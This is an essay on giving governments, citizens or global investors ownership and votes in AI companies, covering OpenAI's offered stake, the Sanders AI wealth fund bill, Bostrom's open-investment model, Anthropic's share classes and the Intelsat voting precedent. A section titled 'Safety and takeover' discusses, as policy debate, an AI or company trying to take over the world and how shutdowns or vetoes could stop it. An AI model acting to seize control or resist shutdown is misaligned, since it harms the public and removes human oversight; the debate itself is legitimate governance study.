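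The stake OpenAI has offered may give the public no say. Voting rights and the choice of administrator were both unsettled in July, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation legally controls the company in any case. Nothing OpenAI has offered so far would give the public a say in the other seven decisions. OpenAI's motives may also not be purely philanthropic. The offer was reported days after Washington delayed the release of the company's GPT-5.6 model, and an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that it looked like a political move to gain favour with the administration.

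### Sanders's 50 per cent

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wants the public to have both the income and the votes from AI companies' shares. On 18 June 2026 he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), which would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in new shares, that would give a public fund half their stock. As American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains, a company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 to the Treasury, so a 10 per cent owner's stake would fall to 5 per cent. The Treasury would receive half of each class of share, including any class with extra votes, and would take a matching number whenever the company issued more. Company charters could not prevent this.

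*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current prices. An annual payout of five per cent would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each resident. Half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic were together worth about $900 billion at their mid-2026 valuations, roughly 13 per cent of the fund's estimated value. Most of the rest would have to come from chipmakers and the AI businesses of the large technology companies.

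The citizen dividend is less certain than the arithmetic suggests. The bill would let Congress spend 5 per cent of the fund's average market value each year, but no payment may force the fund to sell shares. Unless the fund's managers chose to sell, and so gave up votes, the cash would have to come from company dividends. Companies pay dividends to all shareholders, so they would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. OpenAI could not contribute for now because of its heavy losses.

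Sanders's office also argues that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the loss, not the government. The Treasury would have paid nothing for its shares, but the payout depends on the market value, so if AI stocks fell by half, the $1,030 would fall to about $515. The bill's findings include a precedent for such swings in Alaska's dividend, which was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

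A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and cast its votes. The President would choose four members from names supplied by the Senate majority leader and three from names supplied by the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four members could belong to one party. One place would go to a representative of labour, and others to people with experience of public investment funds, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security. Members would serve five years, and the President could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

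The commission would also place as many directors as its shares allowed on each company's board. Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of the other shareholders, who could not sue them for it. The bill would give the commission a good deal of control over the companies. Citizens would receive payments but would not elect the commissioners or the directors, so they would have only indirect influence, through national elections. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, but a commissioner could not be removed mid-term for voting badly if the votes were honest.

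### Landlords as well as developers

A public stake in an AI developer does not necessarily give the public a vote over the data centres where its models run. The US government already has a similarly limited holding. The Pentagon invested in a gallium project at Alcoa's refinery in Western Australia, but the Cato Institute leaves Alcoa out of its count of companies with government stakes because the government owns part of the project and none of the company.

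A 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would give the government no vote over the campuses in Milam County and Ohio, because SB Energy will own them. OpenAI itself holds about 5 per cent of SB Energy, but its managers would decide how to vote those shares, and the government's indirect interest in SB Energy would be about a quarter of one per cent. A stake in Nvidia would not give the government a vote either, because Nvidia's SB Energy shares are non-voting.

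The Sanders bill comes closest to closing the gap because it covers the whole chain. It applies to any company or partnership with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics. A site counts as an AI data centre if its operator uses it to develop or run AI models at scale, or if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or equipment to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. Computing infrastructure means the chips, servers, networks and storage in these sites. AI services means developing or selling models whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations.

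SB Energy could qualify while still fairly small. It should earn an average of about $167 million a year in rent from its 50-megawatt Austin campus. At that rate, a landlord with about 60 megawatts under lease would owe the Treasury half its stock, and the first 800 megawatts in Ohio would take SB Energy far past the threshold. The bill also adds together the receipts of companies under common control, so SoftBank's other AI businesses might push it past the threshold sooner. The commission could then vote at the developer, the landlord and the chip supplier, which would give it a say in nearly all eight decisions, but not over permits or the public electricity grid.

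A less noticed part of the bill would break up most compute consortia. Within 90 days, each covered company would have to give up any business outside AI. It could not belong to a company with other lines of business, share directors with a non-AI company or join a joint venture with one. SoftBank, which also owns telephone and investment businesses, could not keep SB Energy. Blackstone, which invests far beyond AI, could not hold a majority stake in its data-centre venture with Google. Stargate, as first announced, would have been unlawful.

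Sanders's office presents this requirement as a way to separate large technology companies' AI businesses from the rest, so that the public's stake is in the AI business. As drafted, it goes much further. The bill does not define what it means for another entity to "hold" an AI company, so read literally it might even stop pension funds from owning AI shares. Congress would presumably fix that, but if it did not, the public could acquire half of companies that had just lost their main backers.

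### What 5, 10 and 50 per cent can block

Suppose that every share has one vote and every shareholder votes. If a proposal needs a fraction *t* of the votes, a holder with a fraction *s* can block it alone whenever the remaining fraction, 1 − *s*, is less than *t*. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, requires more than half the votes by default for mergers and charter changes. Under that rule, the results are as follows.

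| Government's stake | Share of the other votes needed to defeat it | Proposals it can block alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Just over 52.6% | Only those needing more than 95% |
| 10% | Just over 55.6% | Only those needing more than 90% |
| 50% | Impossible, even if all the others unite | All those needing a majority |

A stake of 5 or 10 per cent can therefore tip a close vote but can block almost nothing alone. Even if a company's charter required a two-thirds supermajority, the government would need more than a third of the votes to block a proposal. A gift of ordinary shares would carry even less weight at companies such as Meta, where founders hold shares with extra votes. The Sanders bill would address this by taking half of every class of shares.

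A 50 per cent stake would let the commission veto every merger and charter change, and Sanders's office says one purpose of the votes is to block harmful decisions. But the commission could not pass anything without at least one other vote. It would have a majority only at companies that underpaid the tax, where the penalty would raise the government's share to 60 per cent.

The difference between blocking a decision and forcing one matters most for a pause or shutdown. Shareholders do not vote on whether to train a model, and in most companies managers make that decision under powers the board has already given them. If the government's directors made up half the board, they could reject a new proposal, such as a contract for another campus, but they could not order managers to stop a training run over the objections of the other half. Nor would a blocking stake let the government shut down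 an AI system that is already running.

A golden share could cover the same decision without any ordinary shares, if its terms made that decision subject to the holder's consent. For example, OpenAI might need consent before training a model above a certain size, or before restarting one after a serious accident. If the holder did nothing, the machines would stay off. Nobody has reported that Washington is seeking such terms from an AI developer, and the US Steel share mainly protects factories and jobs.

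### Owner, customer and regulator

Critics from both parties worry that the state would be the shareholder, customer and regulator of the same companies. Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, compared the government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, asked who would get the contract if the Pentagon owned stock in one supplier and a competitor offered a better price.

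In AI, the conflict could affect safety. When officials delayed GPT-5.6, the government owned no shares in OpenAI. If it had owned 5 per cent and the delay had cut the company's value by a tenth, the public fund would have lost about $4.3 billion. Under the Sanders bill, a rule that took a tenth off the value of every covered company would cost the fund $700 billion and reduce each person's yearly cheque by about $100. Both voters and officials would then have a reason to want models released quickly.

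The federal government already shares in companies' profits through corporation tax, which takes 21 per cent of taxable profit, a bigger claim than a 5 per cent shareholding. But every company pays the tax, so it gives officials no reason to favour OpenAI over its rivals, whereas a stake in OpenAI alone would. OpenAI has suggested that all the leading developers contribute equal stakes, which would remove that bias.

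Equal stakes bring a different problem, because an owner of every competitor gains little when one takes customers from another. The American Action Forum points out that American competition law bars one person from serving as a director of two competing companies, and it fears that government directors with identical instructions would have the same effect as a shared director. The Sanders bill forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate how rivals compete, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce this. If enforced, the ban might also prevent the commission from pausing all the developers at once, and a pause that covered only some would give the lead to those that continued.

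Supporters of public stakes can separate the shareholder from the regulator by barring the officials who hold the shares from writing rules or awarding contracts. Under Sanders's proposal, commissioners could not own AI shares, work for a covered company for five years after leaving, or use the fund to rescue a failing firm. But the commission would be part of the Treasury Department, and two of its five goals, public safety and fair competition, are normally a regulator's job. This overlap is deliberate, because Sanders wants the government to use its votes to change how the companies behave. The more Congress insulated the fund from policy, the less useful it would be for that purpose.

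Limiting the government's votes, as at Intel, keeps officials from steering a company through its shareholders' meetings. It does not change the government's interest in a high share price, and it may not restrain a determined president much. According to CBS News, the White House was instrumental in Jensen Huang's return as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, after the board had dismissed him. The government owned no part of Nvidia at the time. Its influence came from being a regulator and a customer, and limits on shareholder votes would not affect either role.

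Norway's sovereign wealth fund, worth about $2.1 trillion, follows a stricter rule. It may not hold more than 10 per cent of the voting shares in any one listed company, apart from some property companies. An American fund with that cap could accept OpenAI's 5 per cent but not Sanders's 50, and could rarely block a decision. The cap works in Norway partly because the fund invests only abroad, so the Norwegian government seldom regulates the companies in which it holds shares. The American government would be the main regulator of the American AI companies in its fund, whatever the cap.

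If the aim is only to share the profits, Congress could tax AI companies and distribute the money. The AI governance adviser Kevin Bankston responded to OpenAI's offer with "JUST. TAX. THEM." Neither a tax nor the 5 per cent stake would give the public a say over how a company uses its machines. One advantage of shares over a tax on profits is that they gain value while a company is growing and reporting losses, as OpenAI is.

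A golden share that pays no dividend, by contrast, gives its holder no financial reason to go easy on the company. But it puts a great deal of trust in the president, whose officials would in practice decide when to use it. The American Action Forum's warning that government stakes will serve political agendas applies especially to a veto that requires no vote or published reasons. If Congress created a golden share for AI developers, it could require a public explanation for each veto and allow a court or a congressional vote to overturn it.

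### Trump's remarks and the new Congress

Trump has sounded interested in the government owning part of the AI industry but has not committed to it. In June 2026 he told reporters that an arrangement with OpenAI "could be a beautiful thing". *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 October that he had told TIME "I might" when the magazine brought up stakes in both companies. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters in July that Anthropic had held no talks with the administration about a stake.

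On 23 November Trump told CNBC that he would have loved a stake in Nvidia but did not want to be sued, and he later said that it was "probably not too late", according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Should Take Seriously'* reported that White House officials said people should take the remarks seriously, and that Nvidia's shares rose by nearly 5 per cent. Trump did not specify the size of a stake or announce a plan.

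A US government stake in Nvidia would make the conflict of interest acute. Washington decides which chips Nvidia may export, and under a January 2026 rule it already collects a share of the proceeds from some AI chip sales to China. Mint estimates that share at 15 to 20 per cent. Trump also personally owns tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, according to his financial disclosures. The White House says independent institutions manage his investments.

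A government stake in OpenAI would probably need an act of Congress, since the CHIPS Act, which covered the Intel deal, does not extend to AI developers. BillTrack50 (2026) listed one sponsor for the Sanders bill and no action after its referral to the Senate Finance Committee in June. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, although the broader idea of sharing AI profits had supporters in both parties.

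Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections and take over in January 2027. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders will have to reintroduce his, and Trump could veto it if it passed. DeHaven expects the new majority to look first at the stakes the administration has already taken. Some Democrats have asked for documents on three of the mining and materials deals. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would give a Pentagon office express authority until 2037 to buy stakes in suppliers of minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries. But it would also require the Pentagon to send Congress the unredacted terms of its past investments within 30 days.

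## Shares open to investors everywhere

Sanders's fund would give Americans a stake in AI companies but leave out the other 96 per cent of the world's population. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more listed companies build artificial general intelligence (AGI), with people and governments in any country able to buy shares. AGI here means AI that matches capable humans at essentially all economically relevant mental work. Bostrom describes the proposal as roughly the present arrangement with improvements. He doesn't hold the view with great conviction, but wanted a worked-out version to compare with its rivals, such as an American "Manhattan Project" for AGI.

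### How the model works

In Bostrom's fullest example, a single American company, "AGI Corp", lists on the stock market. Individuals, pension funds, charities and sovereign wealth funds anywhere in the world may buy its shares. Even strategic rivals of the United States may buy them, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. Under the company's charter, the board meets more often and has better means of checking on managers than the boards of most large firms.

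The company obeys the law of the country where it is incorporated. That government can ban a product, or stop work on more advanced models until the company meets safety standards. In return, the government promises not to nationalise the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell. Bostrom would like laws and treaties to contain these promises, but he thinks informal pledges are better than nothing. The promises would rule out measures like the Sanders bill. Bostrom is less hostile to a golden share, though he regards one held by a government as a form of soft nationalisation.

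In the single-company version, governments would also help AGI Corp gain a big lead by subsidizing it, making rules that hold back its competitors, and letting it buy them. Without these provisions, the version with several companies would be close to today's market. Bostrom does not choose between the two.

### Votes and profit in separate hands

Bostrom's illustration has three classes of share, A, B and C, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy Class A shares. Classes B and C could be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and founders and other key parties might receive Class C. Suppose that AGI Corp issues a million A shares, 100,000 B shares and 2,000 C shares, and that every share earns the same dividend.

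| Class | Shares | Votes per share | Portion of the company | Portion of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | 1 | 90.7% | 25% |
| B | 100,000 | 10 | 9.1% | 25% |
| C | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 50% |

If the company paid out $100 million, the C holders would together receive about $181,000. They could block any proposal that needed a majority, and pass one with the support of a single A share.

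Bostrom's 20 per cent limit applies to share purchases, but to prevent domination it would have to apply to votes, because the classes carry different numbers of votes per share. A country that bought a fifth of all the shares, all of them Class A, would have 5.5 per cent of the votes. If it instead bought every Class B and Class C share and made up the rest of its fifth with Class A shares, it would have 78 per cent.

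Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has since listed shares under a structure of this kind. On 19 November 2026 it became the first frontier AI company to go public, raising $81.3 billion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The public can buy only one of its five classes of share, Class A, which carries one vote per share. The company's seven founders jointly hold a single Class F share, which has no claim on profit but carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. A separate trust elects most of the board.

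According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder also owns Class A shares that carry another 1.6 per cent of the votes. Together the founders have about 61 per cent. Their holdings imply that the 980 million shares sold in the listing carry only 6 or 7 per cent of the votes. Buying more would not help outsiders much, because the founders' 50.1 per cent cannot be diluted.

Small investors received 15 per cent of the offering, about $12 billion, and around half of the institutions that applied got nothing (The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026)). Suppliers including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google bought $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the offering. Anyone with access to a broker can now buy shares, so the listing meets Bostrom's condition of openness, but it gave investors far more access to the company's profit than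 to voting power.

Anthropic argues that founders who are safe from investor pressure can put its mission ahead of returns. That may be true, but it is a reason to trust the founders, and wide ownership adds little to it. Meta, whose founder also holds extra votes, resisted for years when shareholder activists raised child safety at its annual meetings, and the activists could not make it act. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about child safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

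### Why Bostrom trusts property law

Any arrangement for governing AGI will come under great strain if the technology becomes as valuable as its developers expect. Bostrom would rather rely on rules that courts have long enforced than on an institution designed for the purpose. As an example of a weaker promise, he cites Roosevelt and Churchill's agreements in 1943 and 1944 that the United States and Britain would continue full cooperation on atomic energy after the war. In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off, and Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense.

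A ratified treaty is firmer, but if Congress later passes a law that contradicts it, American courts follow the newer law and give the treaty partner no remedy. Property, however, is protected by the US Constitution. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to follow due process and pay just compensation when it takes someone's property, and foreign shareholders can sue too. On this reasoning, a Norwegian pension fund has a better legal claim to its Nvidia shares than Norway would have to a seat on a treaty body.

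Bostrom also hopes that wide shareholding would protect AGI Corp politically, by giving powerful people in many countries, including the United States, a reason to defend it. Multinational companies that build in countries with unreliable courts sometimes bring in prominent local families as co-investors for similar protection, because a government will hesitate to seize what those families own. He would add physical safeguards, such as spreading data centres over several countries or giving groups of states a shared means of switching them off.

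American courts do sometimes restrain the government on a company's behalf. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), a federal court in California ruled in August 2026 that the Department of War's supply-chain designation of Anthropic was unlawful retaliation. But compensation is a poor substitute for control, as one of Bostrom's own cases shows. The US military seized the Black Hills of South Dakota in 1876–77, although a treaty had guaranteed them to the Sioux. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled the seizure an illegal taking and awarded $100 million, which the Sioux have refused ever since because they want the land. A state that had bought AGI shares to influence the technology could likewise be compensated for its shares but lose its votes.

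Foreign shareholders' votes are also easier to take away than their dividends. The US government reviews foreign investment in sensitive companies, and can cap foreign ownership or restrict investors' voting rights and access to information. Emergency laws let it freeze foreigners' assets. Bostrom acknowledges these powers. They matter most in the case he cares about, because AGI with military uses would prompt a president to use them.

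### Is open investment fairer than national ownership?

The fairness argument rests on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. Bostrom puts the Gini of global wealth at about 0.89. Standard databases do not measure share ownership, so he estimates its Gini at 0.90 to 0.92, reasoning that shares are more concentrated than other wealth. In the United States, for example, the richest 1 per cent own 54 per cent of listed shares and about 35 per cent of all wealth.

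He then considers a nationalised American project and assumes, generously, that every citizen has an equal stake. If a fraction *p* of the world's people own everything in equal parts, the Gini coefficient is 1 − *p*. Americans are 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so the Gini is about 0.96. By this measure, ownership through the stock market is slightly less unequal than equal ownership by all Americans.

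The formula's result also depends heavily on which public owns the project. If 8 to 10 per cent of humanity owned it equally, the Gini would be 0.90 to 0.92. The citizens of the United States and the European Union together make up nearly 10 per cent, so a joint project of theirs would be about as equal as open investment. A project owned only by Indian citizens would score about 0.82, which is much more equal. Bostrom's argument is good against ownership by one country of America's size, but much weaker against ownership by several countries together.

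His estimate also assumes that ownership of AGI Corp would follow the same pattern as share ownership in general. It would probably be more concentrated, at least at first, because founders, employees and early corporate backers own large blocks of a new company.

Voting power can be more concentrated than rights to profit. Suppose a handful of people hold half the votes, as the C holders do in the example above, and the remaining votes follow the global distribution of share ownership. If *G* is the Gini for that distribution, the Gini for votes is 1 − ½(1 − *G*), or 0.95 to 0.96. That is level with the figure for the nationalised project, so the share classes Bostrom himself suggests could eliminate the advantage in control that he claims for his model. At Anthropic, the founders' ordinary shares would raise the figure further.

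The people whose money bought the shares don't always cast the remaining votes, either. Bostrom notes that three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in the large companies of the S&P 500 index. Savers have less control over these managers than voters have over elected representatives, to whom Bostrom compares them. A saver can move to another fund but can't vote the managers out, and many people in workplace pensions have little choice of fund. By the end of the year, index-tracking funds may buy up to 30 per cent of the shares Anthropic offers, according to an estimate by the analytics firm Intropic reported in *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026).

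People with no shares have nothing under either model, and the Gini doesn't measure whether anyone considers their interests. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but asks what realistic alternative would give them more. He suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for them. At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, 1 per cent of the company would cost $12.5 billion, about a tenth of Kenya's annual output, and carry 1 per cent of the votes.

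Bostrom adds that taxes on the profits would pay for public services, and that competition between several AI companies would pass some of the gains to customers. Both would make the benefits more equal. But a lower price for ChatGPT would not give the student in Nairobi any say in what OpenAI builds, and Bostrom concedes that by default most of the tax would go to the country where the company is incorporated.

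### Safety and takeover

Bostrom's critics on the forum LessWrong worried more about who would stop a dangerous project than about how profits would be distributed. In the discussion of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, one complained that nothing in the model deals with an AI that tries to take over the world, or with a company that uses its AI to do so. Bostrom agreed that the model does not particularly address an AI takeover, and said that every governance model has the same problem. He said the government could guard against a takeover by a company by watching companies closely. He added that the model has two veto points, since the company can decline to build a system and the government can forbid it, whereas a state-run project has only one.

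A researcher from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, rejected the claim that all models share the problem. The institute's own plan would address the danger directly by halting development before anyone built a superintelligence. Bostrom says his model is not meant for people who want to stop AGI, and he thinks researchers are more likely to align AI with human wishes than governments are to shut it down. They therefore disagree about how feasible a halt is, and share ownership has little bearing on that.

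The two vetoes have some value, but the company's veto adds safety only when the company would refuse a step that the government would allow. Competition discourages such a refusal because a rival may take the step instead, as Bostrom recognises. The actual market has several companies, though another commenter argued that the single-company version would remove this pressure and let AGI Corp slow down without losing its lead. Foreign shareholders hold neither veto unless they have enough votes to control the board.

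That leaves most of the oversight to regulation in the company's home country. Bostrom concedes that ordinary rule-making would be too slow if AI advanced very fast, and proposes regular meetings with a government task force, or officials stationed inside the company. *Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025) compares the model with its rivals in a table based partly on Bostrom's views and partly on independent judgement. The table rates the model's ability to enforce safety standards as medium, above the status quo but below state-run projects. It lists the home government and the leaders of the AI companies as controlling the project, and investors only as receiving benefits and a share of control.

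Ownership spread across many countries protects the company from seizure, but it may also protect it from regulation. If politicians and wealthy families in many countries own AGI Corp, a strict safety rule costs them money, just as nationalisation would. One LessWrong commenter made a similar point about Anthropic's early investors, who lose money if they lobby for rules that lower its value. Critics see the same conflict of interest in a government stake, but here it would affect more people in more countries.

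Wei Dai, another commenter on Bostrom's paper, objected that the model would reward founders and early investors for increasing the danger. Dai had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, and recalled that the manager of the investment vehicle, not Dai, would have cast the votes. Anthropic closed its first day of trading at about $1.3 trillion. Bostrom replied that the economy today rarely ties rewards to this kind of risk, and that he favoured a presumption against confiscating money from people who invested under the rules of the time. He would accept higher taxes, such as an extra 10 per cent on gains above $1 trillion, but not rates close to 100 per cent.

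Others doubted that the United States could credibly promise anything under Trump. Bostrom thought this overstated, because investors still buy American assets and long-term government bonds do not pay unusually high interest. Bond prices are decent evidence that investors expect repayment, but much weaker evidence that Washington would let a Chinese state fund vote on the direction of an AGI company.

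### Shareholders in a consortium

Bostrom's example assumes a company that owns its data centres. Anthropic, by contrast, has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments with partners including Amazon and Google. Its shareholders have the same problem as a government with a stake in OpenAI, because they own part of a company that rents its data centres.

An investor who wanted influence over the whole Milam County campus would need shares in both SB Energy, which chose the site, and OpenAI, which decides how to use it. Neither company is listed yet, though OpenAI may list as early as 2027. SoftBank controls SB Energy and the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI, so an outside investor could own large stakes in both companies and still be outvoted.

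Of the eight decisions, shareholders would have the most direct influence over how profit is divided, through dividends and the share price. They would have some say over who pays and owns, because they usually vote on mergers and changes to the charter, but they would have no control over lenders and guarantors. They could influence the other six decisions only by electing directors or suing them, and companies can block both. Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* reports that Musk controls about 85 per cent of the votes at SpaceX, which also develops AI, and that Texas law lets the company bar lawsuits by shareholders who together own less than 3 per cent. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before its listing, 3 per cent would have cost $45 billion.

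Safety regulation is also more complicated when a developer and its data centre have different owners. If an American developer rents a data centre in Norway, the United States can regulate the developer and Norway can regulate the data centre. A Norwegian shareholder in the developer would probably have less power over that site than the Norwegian government, even if the government owned no shares.

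## Weighted votes among states: the Intelsat precedent

States can own a technology together and vote on how to run it, instead of buying shares in a company. From 1964, the members of Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, jointly owned the satellites that carried telephone calls and television between continents, and each member's votes matched its share of the cost. Intelsat is a useful comparison for compute consortia because a private American company, with its own shareholders, managed the satellites and cast the American votes.

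### A private company with three public directors

In 1960 AT&T, which handled almost all international telephone calls from the United States, told regulators it planned its own satellite network. It was working on medium-altitude satellites, which needed costly ground stations, and most of its traffic ran between America and Europe. But the US government wanted a network that also reached poorer countries, where it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar tell this story in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

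Government departments disagreed about who should own the network. The Department of Defense preferred a private company because it thought legislation for a public one would take too long. The State Department wanted public ownership so that it could negotiate with foreign governments itself, and the Justice Department feared a private monopoly. According to *The Communications Satellite Corporation* (Schrader, 1965), the Senate split along similar lines, and Nicholas Katzenbach of the Justice Department devised a mixed scheme. In *Lee Loevinger*, an interview for COMSAT History, Loevinger recalled suggesting to Katzenbach that the President appoint some of the directors. Loevinger believed this suggestion probably did as much as anything to break the deadlock.

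The US *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), with a board of 15 American citizens. Telephone and telegraph companies that owned shares, known as carriers, elected six directors, and the other shareholders elected another six. The President appointed the remaining three with the Senate's consent. Carriers could own up to half the shares, and no other shareholder could own more than 10 per cent. Foreigners could hold at most a fifth of the shares outside the carriers' half, so other countries could not expect to gain a say by buying shares.

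Eight votes made a majority, so neither group of shareholders could win alone. Schrader expected the President's three appointees to hold the balance of power. But the Attorney General ruled that they held private office, and Congress's debates contain some evidence that they owed their duty to the corporation. They could settle a split vote, but unlike the public directors in the Sanders bill, they had no public instructions to carry out.

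*Public Law 91-3* (1969) tied the carriers' seats on COMSAT's board to their shareholding. The carriers would elect five directors if they held 40 to 45 per cent of the shares, four if they held 35 to 40 per cent, and none if they held less than 8 per cent. The other shareholders gained every seat that the carriers lost. Once the carriers held less than 40 per cent, the other shareholders would have at least eight directors, enough to outvote the carriers' directors and the public's three directors, appointed by the President, combined. The public directors' votes might then no longer affect the outcome. According to the US Code, the rules on COMSAT's board lapsed in March 2000.

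Regulation gave the government more control over COMSAT than its directors did. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set COMSAT's rates and had to approve its borrowing, its later share issues and the technical design of the system. If the Secretary of State judged that a link to a particular country was in the national interest, the FCC had to start proceedings to require it. In 1963 the FCC approved a $600,000 bank loan but reserved $500,000 of it for research and design, and COMSAT complained that the FCC was doing the directors' job.

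Foreign policy caused another difficulty. COMSAT could hold business talks with other governments, advised by the State Department and supervised by the President. Schrader thought some governments might object to negotiating with a private company when their own networks were public. Levin (1965), in *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites*, noted doubt about whether the United States could disclaim responsibility for what COMSAT did abroad when the President had appointed three of its directors.

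### The 1964 bargain

The United States kept the Intelsat talks out of the United Nations because it feared that the Soviet Union would delay them and expected developing countries to demand one vote for each state. European governments considered a rival system but lacked the technology, so they negotiated as a bloc. The United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight.

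The 19 founding members agreed on interim terms in August 1964, two years after Congress created COMSAT. Europe temporarily accepted American control in exchange for a commitment to negotiate a permanent agreement that would let all members help decide general policy. Both sides expected Europe's technology, and so its bargaining position, to improve. The Americans wanted control early because they thought the choice of satellite would matter most.

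Each member received a quota, which fixed its share of the costs, ownership and votes. The planned cost was $200 million, so Britain, with a quota of 8.4 per cent, owed $16.8 million. Members also paid for the capacity they used, and these charges covered running costs and a return on their investment. The negotiators based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American figure because it included calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

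The annex in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the initial American quota as 61.0 per cent, not the 60.1 per cent that Forethought reports. The founders agreed to shrink their quotas in proportion as new members joined, up to a combined maximum of 17 per cent for the newcomers. At that limit, a quota of 61 per cent would fall to 50.63 per cent (61 × 0.83), still a majority, while a quota of 60.1 per cent would fall to 49.9 per cent, below the floor of 50.5 per cent that Forethought also reports.

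### How the voting rule worked

A committee of members' representatives governed the system. It reached decisions as follows:

1. The members tried to agree unanimously.
2. If they failed, a majority of the votes cast was enough for ordinary matters. The United States could provide that alone.
3. On 14 listed matters, a proposal needed the votes of the largest member plus at least 12.5 more, or 73.5 in all. The list included the type of satellite, budgets, rates, large contracts, launches and COMSAT's fee as manager.
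4. If the committee had not decided after 60 days, the requirement fell to the largest member's votes plus 8.5, or 69.5 in all. This applied only to the choice of satellite for the global network and to budgets, contracts and launches needed for the first stages of the system.

The other members together had 39 votes, so nothing could pass without the United States. Whether they could block an American proposal depended on which voting threshold applied.

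Three blocs took part in the talks. The United States had 61 votes, the Europeans had 30.5, and Canada (3.75), Australia (2.75) and Japan (2.0) had 8.5 between them. The Banzhaf index is one way to measure their power. For each bloc, it counts the coalitions that could pass a proposal with that bloc but not without it.

With a threshold of 73.5 votes, the United States and Europe can win together with 91.5, and all three blocs can win with 100. The United States and Europe are each decisive in both coalitions. The third bloc is decisive in neither, because the United States and Europe can win without it, and it has only 69.5 votes when combined with the United States. If the threshold drops to 69.5, the United States and the third bloc have exactly enough votes to win. The United States is then decisive in three coalitions, and Europe and the third bloc are decisive in one each.

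| Rule | United States | Europe | Canada, Australia and Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Largest member plus 12.5 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Largest member plus 8.5 | 60% | 20% | 20% |

Europe had half as many votes as the United States but equal power on the most important matters. After 60 days, it lost that equality on decisions that could delay construction. The 8.5 figure equals the combined votes of the three other allies, so a united Europe could delay the first global network but could not stop it if those three backed the Americans.

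This calculation assumes that Europe voted as a bloc. Opponents needed more than 26.5 of the 39 non-American votes to block a proposal under the 12.5 rule. Britain, France and West Germany had only 20.6 between them, and the seven largest European members would have had to vote together to reach 27. The Americans could pass a proposal with the support of just Britain and France.

New members would also have changed the result. Once newcomers held the full 17 per cent, Canada, Australia and Japan would have had about 7.1 votes, too few to pass a decision with the Americans even under the 8.5 rule. The newcomers could have replaced Europe as the Americans' partner if they all voted together, though dozens of small members might have found that hard.

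The Banzhaf index also treats every coalition as equally likely, though in practice some are more likely than others. The committee made most of its decisions unanimously, so the voting rule probably mattered mainly because members knew what would happen if talks failed.

### Why the United States gave up control

Negotiations for the permanent agreement began in February 1969. A working group drafted the text from a compromise proposed by Japan and Australia, and the agreement took effect in February 1973, three years later than the founders had planned. The United States lost its dominant position, as everyone had expected in 1964. The new terms capped its votes at 40 per cent and required COMSAT to hand over management to Intelsat's own staff by 1979.

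The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) divided power among three bodies:

| Body | Members | Votes | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly of Parties | Governments | One each, two-thirds to pass matters of substance | Treaty amendments, general policy, advice on members' separate systems |
| Meeting of Signatories | Governments or the telecommunications bodies they named | One each, two-thirds to pass matters of substance | General rules on ground stations, capacity and charges |
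| Board of Governors | Larger investors, and groups of smaller ones | Weighted by use, with a 40% cap | Design, contracts, budgets, actual charges |

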